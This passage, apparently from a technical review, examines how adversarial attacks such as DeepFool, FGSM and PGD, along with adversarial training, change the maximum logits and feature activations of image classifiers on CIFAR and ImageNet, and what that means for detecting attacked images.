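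This contrast comes mostly from when each attack stops. DeepFool stops at a near tie, while PGD can keep widening the winning class's lead. FGSM takes only one step, which changed the label of just 59% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with almost 100% for PGD. DeepFool's smaller effect on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet is consistent with this. Those datasets have more classes that resemble each other, so the top class probably has a smaller lead on clean images, and the maximum logit doesn't have to fall as far to reach a near tie.

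BIM lowered the maximum logit in the 2019 digit classifier, but PGD, a similar attack, raised it here. The difference could be due to a weaker attack in 2019 or to the digit classifier itself.

The softmax baseline gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 86.9% for DeepFool, 81.1% for FGSM and 43.6% for PGD. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so most of the change useful for detection must have been in the gaps between the logits. The overall level of the logits added little to detection for these attacks, unlike for the noise images in the 2019 experiment.

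### Stronger activations in the wrong features

Aigrain and Detyniecki's proposal that unfamiliar images produce weak activations doesn't extend easily to attacked images. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) measured the 512 features that enter the last layer of a ResNet-18 and a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. In both networks, images attacked with PGD-20 generally had higher activations than clean images.

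They also counted how often images of a single class activated each feature, using a threshold of 1% of the largest activation. The attack often activated features that were rarely active on clean images of that class, and it activated the usual features less often. Other classes showed the same pattern. Attacked images therefore lose some of the usual features, but other features add more total activation than is lost.

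The effect of the extra activation depends on the last-layer weights that multiply it. *CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) ranked the features of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by their weight for the true class. Clean images mostly activated features with positive weights, while PGD-20 images tended to strengthen features with negative weights, which lower the true class's logit. In Dietterich and Guyer's most extreme novel image, by contrast, such features had little effect.

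Yan and colleagues also trained a network to suppress features with negative weights and favor those with positive weights. Its accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack rose by 4 percentage points. This suggests that these features contribute to the attack's success, although the method changes how the whole network trains.

The maximum logit can fall even when total activation rises. In the classifier for dogs, birds and cars, suppose an attack changes the dog photograph's activations for fur, beak and wheel from 4, 0.5 and 0 to 2, 4 and 0.5. Their sum rises from 4.5 to 6.5. The table shows the logits for the two sets of weights used earlier.

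| Weights (own feature, others) | Image | "Dog" | "Bird" | "Car" | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1 | Clean | 7.5 | −3 | −4.5 | 7.5 | −4.5 |
| 2, −1 | Attacked | −0.5 | 5.5 | −5 | 5.5 | −5 |
| 4, 1 | Clean | 16.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| 4, 1 | Attacked | 12.5 | 18.5 | 8 | 18.5 | 8 |

With the smaller weights, the maximum and minimum both fall even though the activations are stronger overall. With the larger weights, both rise.

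This makes it hard to account for all the 2019 results with a single explanation. Weak activation lowered all the logits of the teapot photograph because of the larger weights. If the digit classifier had similar weights, an attack that strengthened its features would have raised the mean logit, but attacked digits had lower mean logits. Either the attacks weakened that network's activations overall, or they mainly strengthened features that lower the mean. Aigrain and Detyniecki did not report activations, so both remain possible.

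Bai, Yan and their colleagues also measured activations using PGD-20, which continues after the predicted label changes. A larger lead for the top logit usually needs a longer feature vector, so part of the extra activation may come from those later steps. An attack that stops when the top two logits are nearly tied might not strengthen the features at all.

Lorenz and colleagues' results suggest that the feature vectors differ between attacks. On ImageNet, the distance-based Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of 99.95% for PGD but 52.9% for FGSM and 49.2% for DeepFool. PGD images had very unusual feature vectors, while DeepFool images were about as close to a known class as clean photographs were. The contrast was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the AUROCs were 84.5%, 79.2% and 79.6%.

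The high logits of PGD images don't seem to come from a few extreme activations. ReAct, which caps such activations and helped with unfamiliar photographs, raised the AUROC for PGD images on ImageNet only from 0.12% to 4.15%, so most attacked images still scored higher than clean ones. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that activation is spread more evenly over the features in attacked images.

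### Networks trained on attacked images

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to correctly classify attacked versions of its training images, can also lower the maximum logit. This effect is separate from that of attacking an image. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) compared adversarially trained and ordinary ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*. The adversarially trained networks had much lower maximum logits on average, even for unattacked images. Most of their maximum logits were low, with a long tail of higher values, while those of ordinary networks were spread more evenly around a high average.

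The images were clean, so the lower logits are a property of the network. Suppose clean images have an average maximum logit of 12 in an ordinary network and 5 in an adversarially trained one. Comparing attacked images in the second network with clean images in the first could show a drop of 7 even if the attack didn't change the maximum. A fair comparison uses the same network for both groups.

The gap between the two highest logits was also smaller in the adversarially trained networks. Seguin and colleagues support this with a mathematical model in which attacks change the logits more for images with large gaps. Yet within a single adversarially trained network, the images with the largest gaps were the hardest to attack successfully. A small gap doesn't protect an individual image, since a smaller change in its logits is enough to change the predicted class.

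Lower accuracy may account for part of the difference. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks classified 94.5% of clean images correctly, and the adversarially trained ones 74.0%. Under attack, the ordinary networks classified 0% correctly, and the adversarially trained ones 41.5%. A network with lower accuracy on clean images will usually have smaller leads, whether or not it can resist attacks.

The low logits also depended on how long training lasted. Late in adversarial training, the maximum logits on CIFAR-10 training images rose to a high average, and their distribution became largely symmetric. Despite this, the network remained robust, and its maximum logits on test images stayed mostly low.

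Bai and colleagues found that adversarial training narrowed the gap in feature activation between clean and attacked images, mainly by lowering activations on attacked images. In Yan and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18, about 150 of the 512 features were still much more active on attacked images than on clean ones, and most of these had negative weights for the true class. Under the PGD-20 attack, that network correctly classified 69.0% of car images but only 16.7% of cat images. The most active features for cars also tended to have the largest positive weights, which was less true for cats.

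Lowering the logits directly doesn't reproduce these benefits. Logit squeezing penalizes large logits during training. Seguin and colleagues cite several papers that found such penalties don't make a network robust unless it also trains on altered images.
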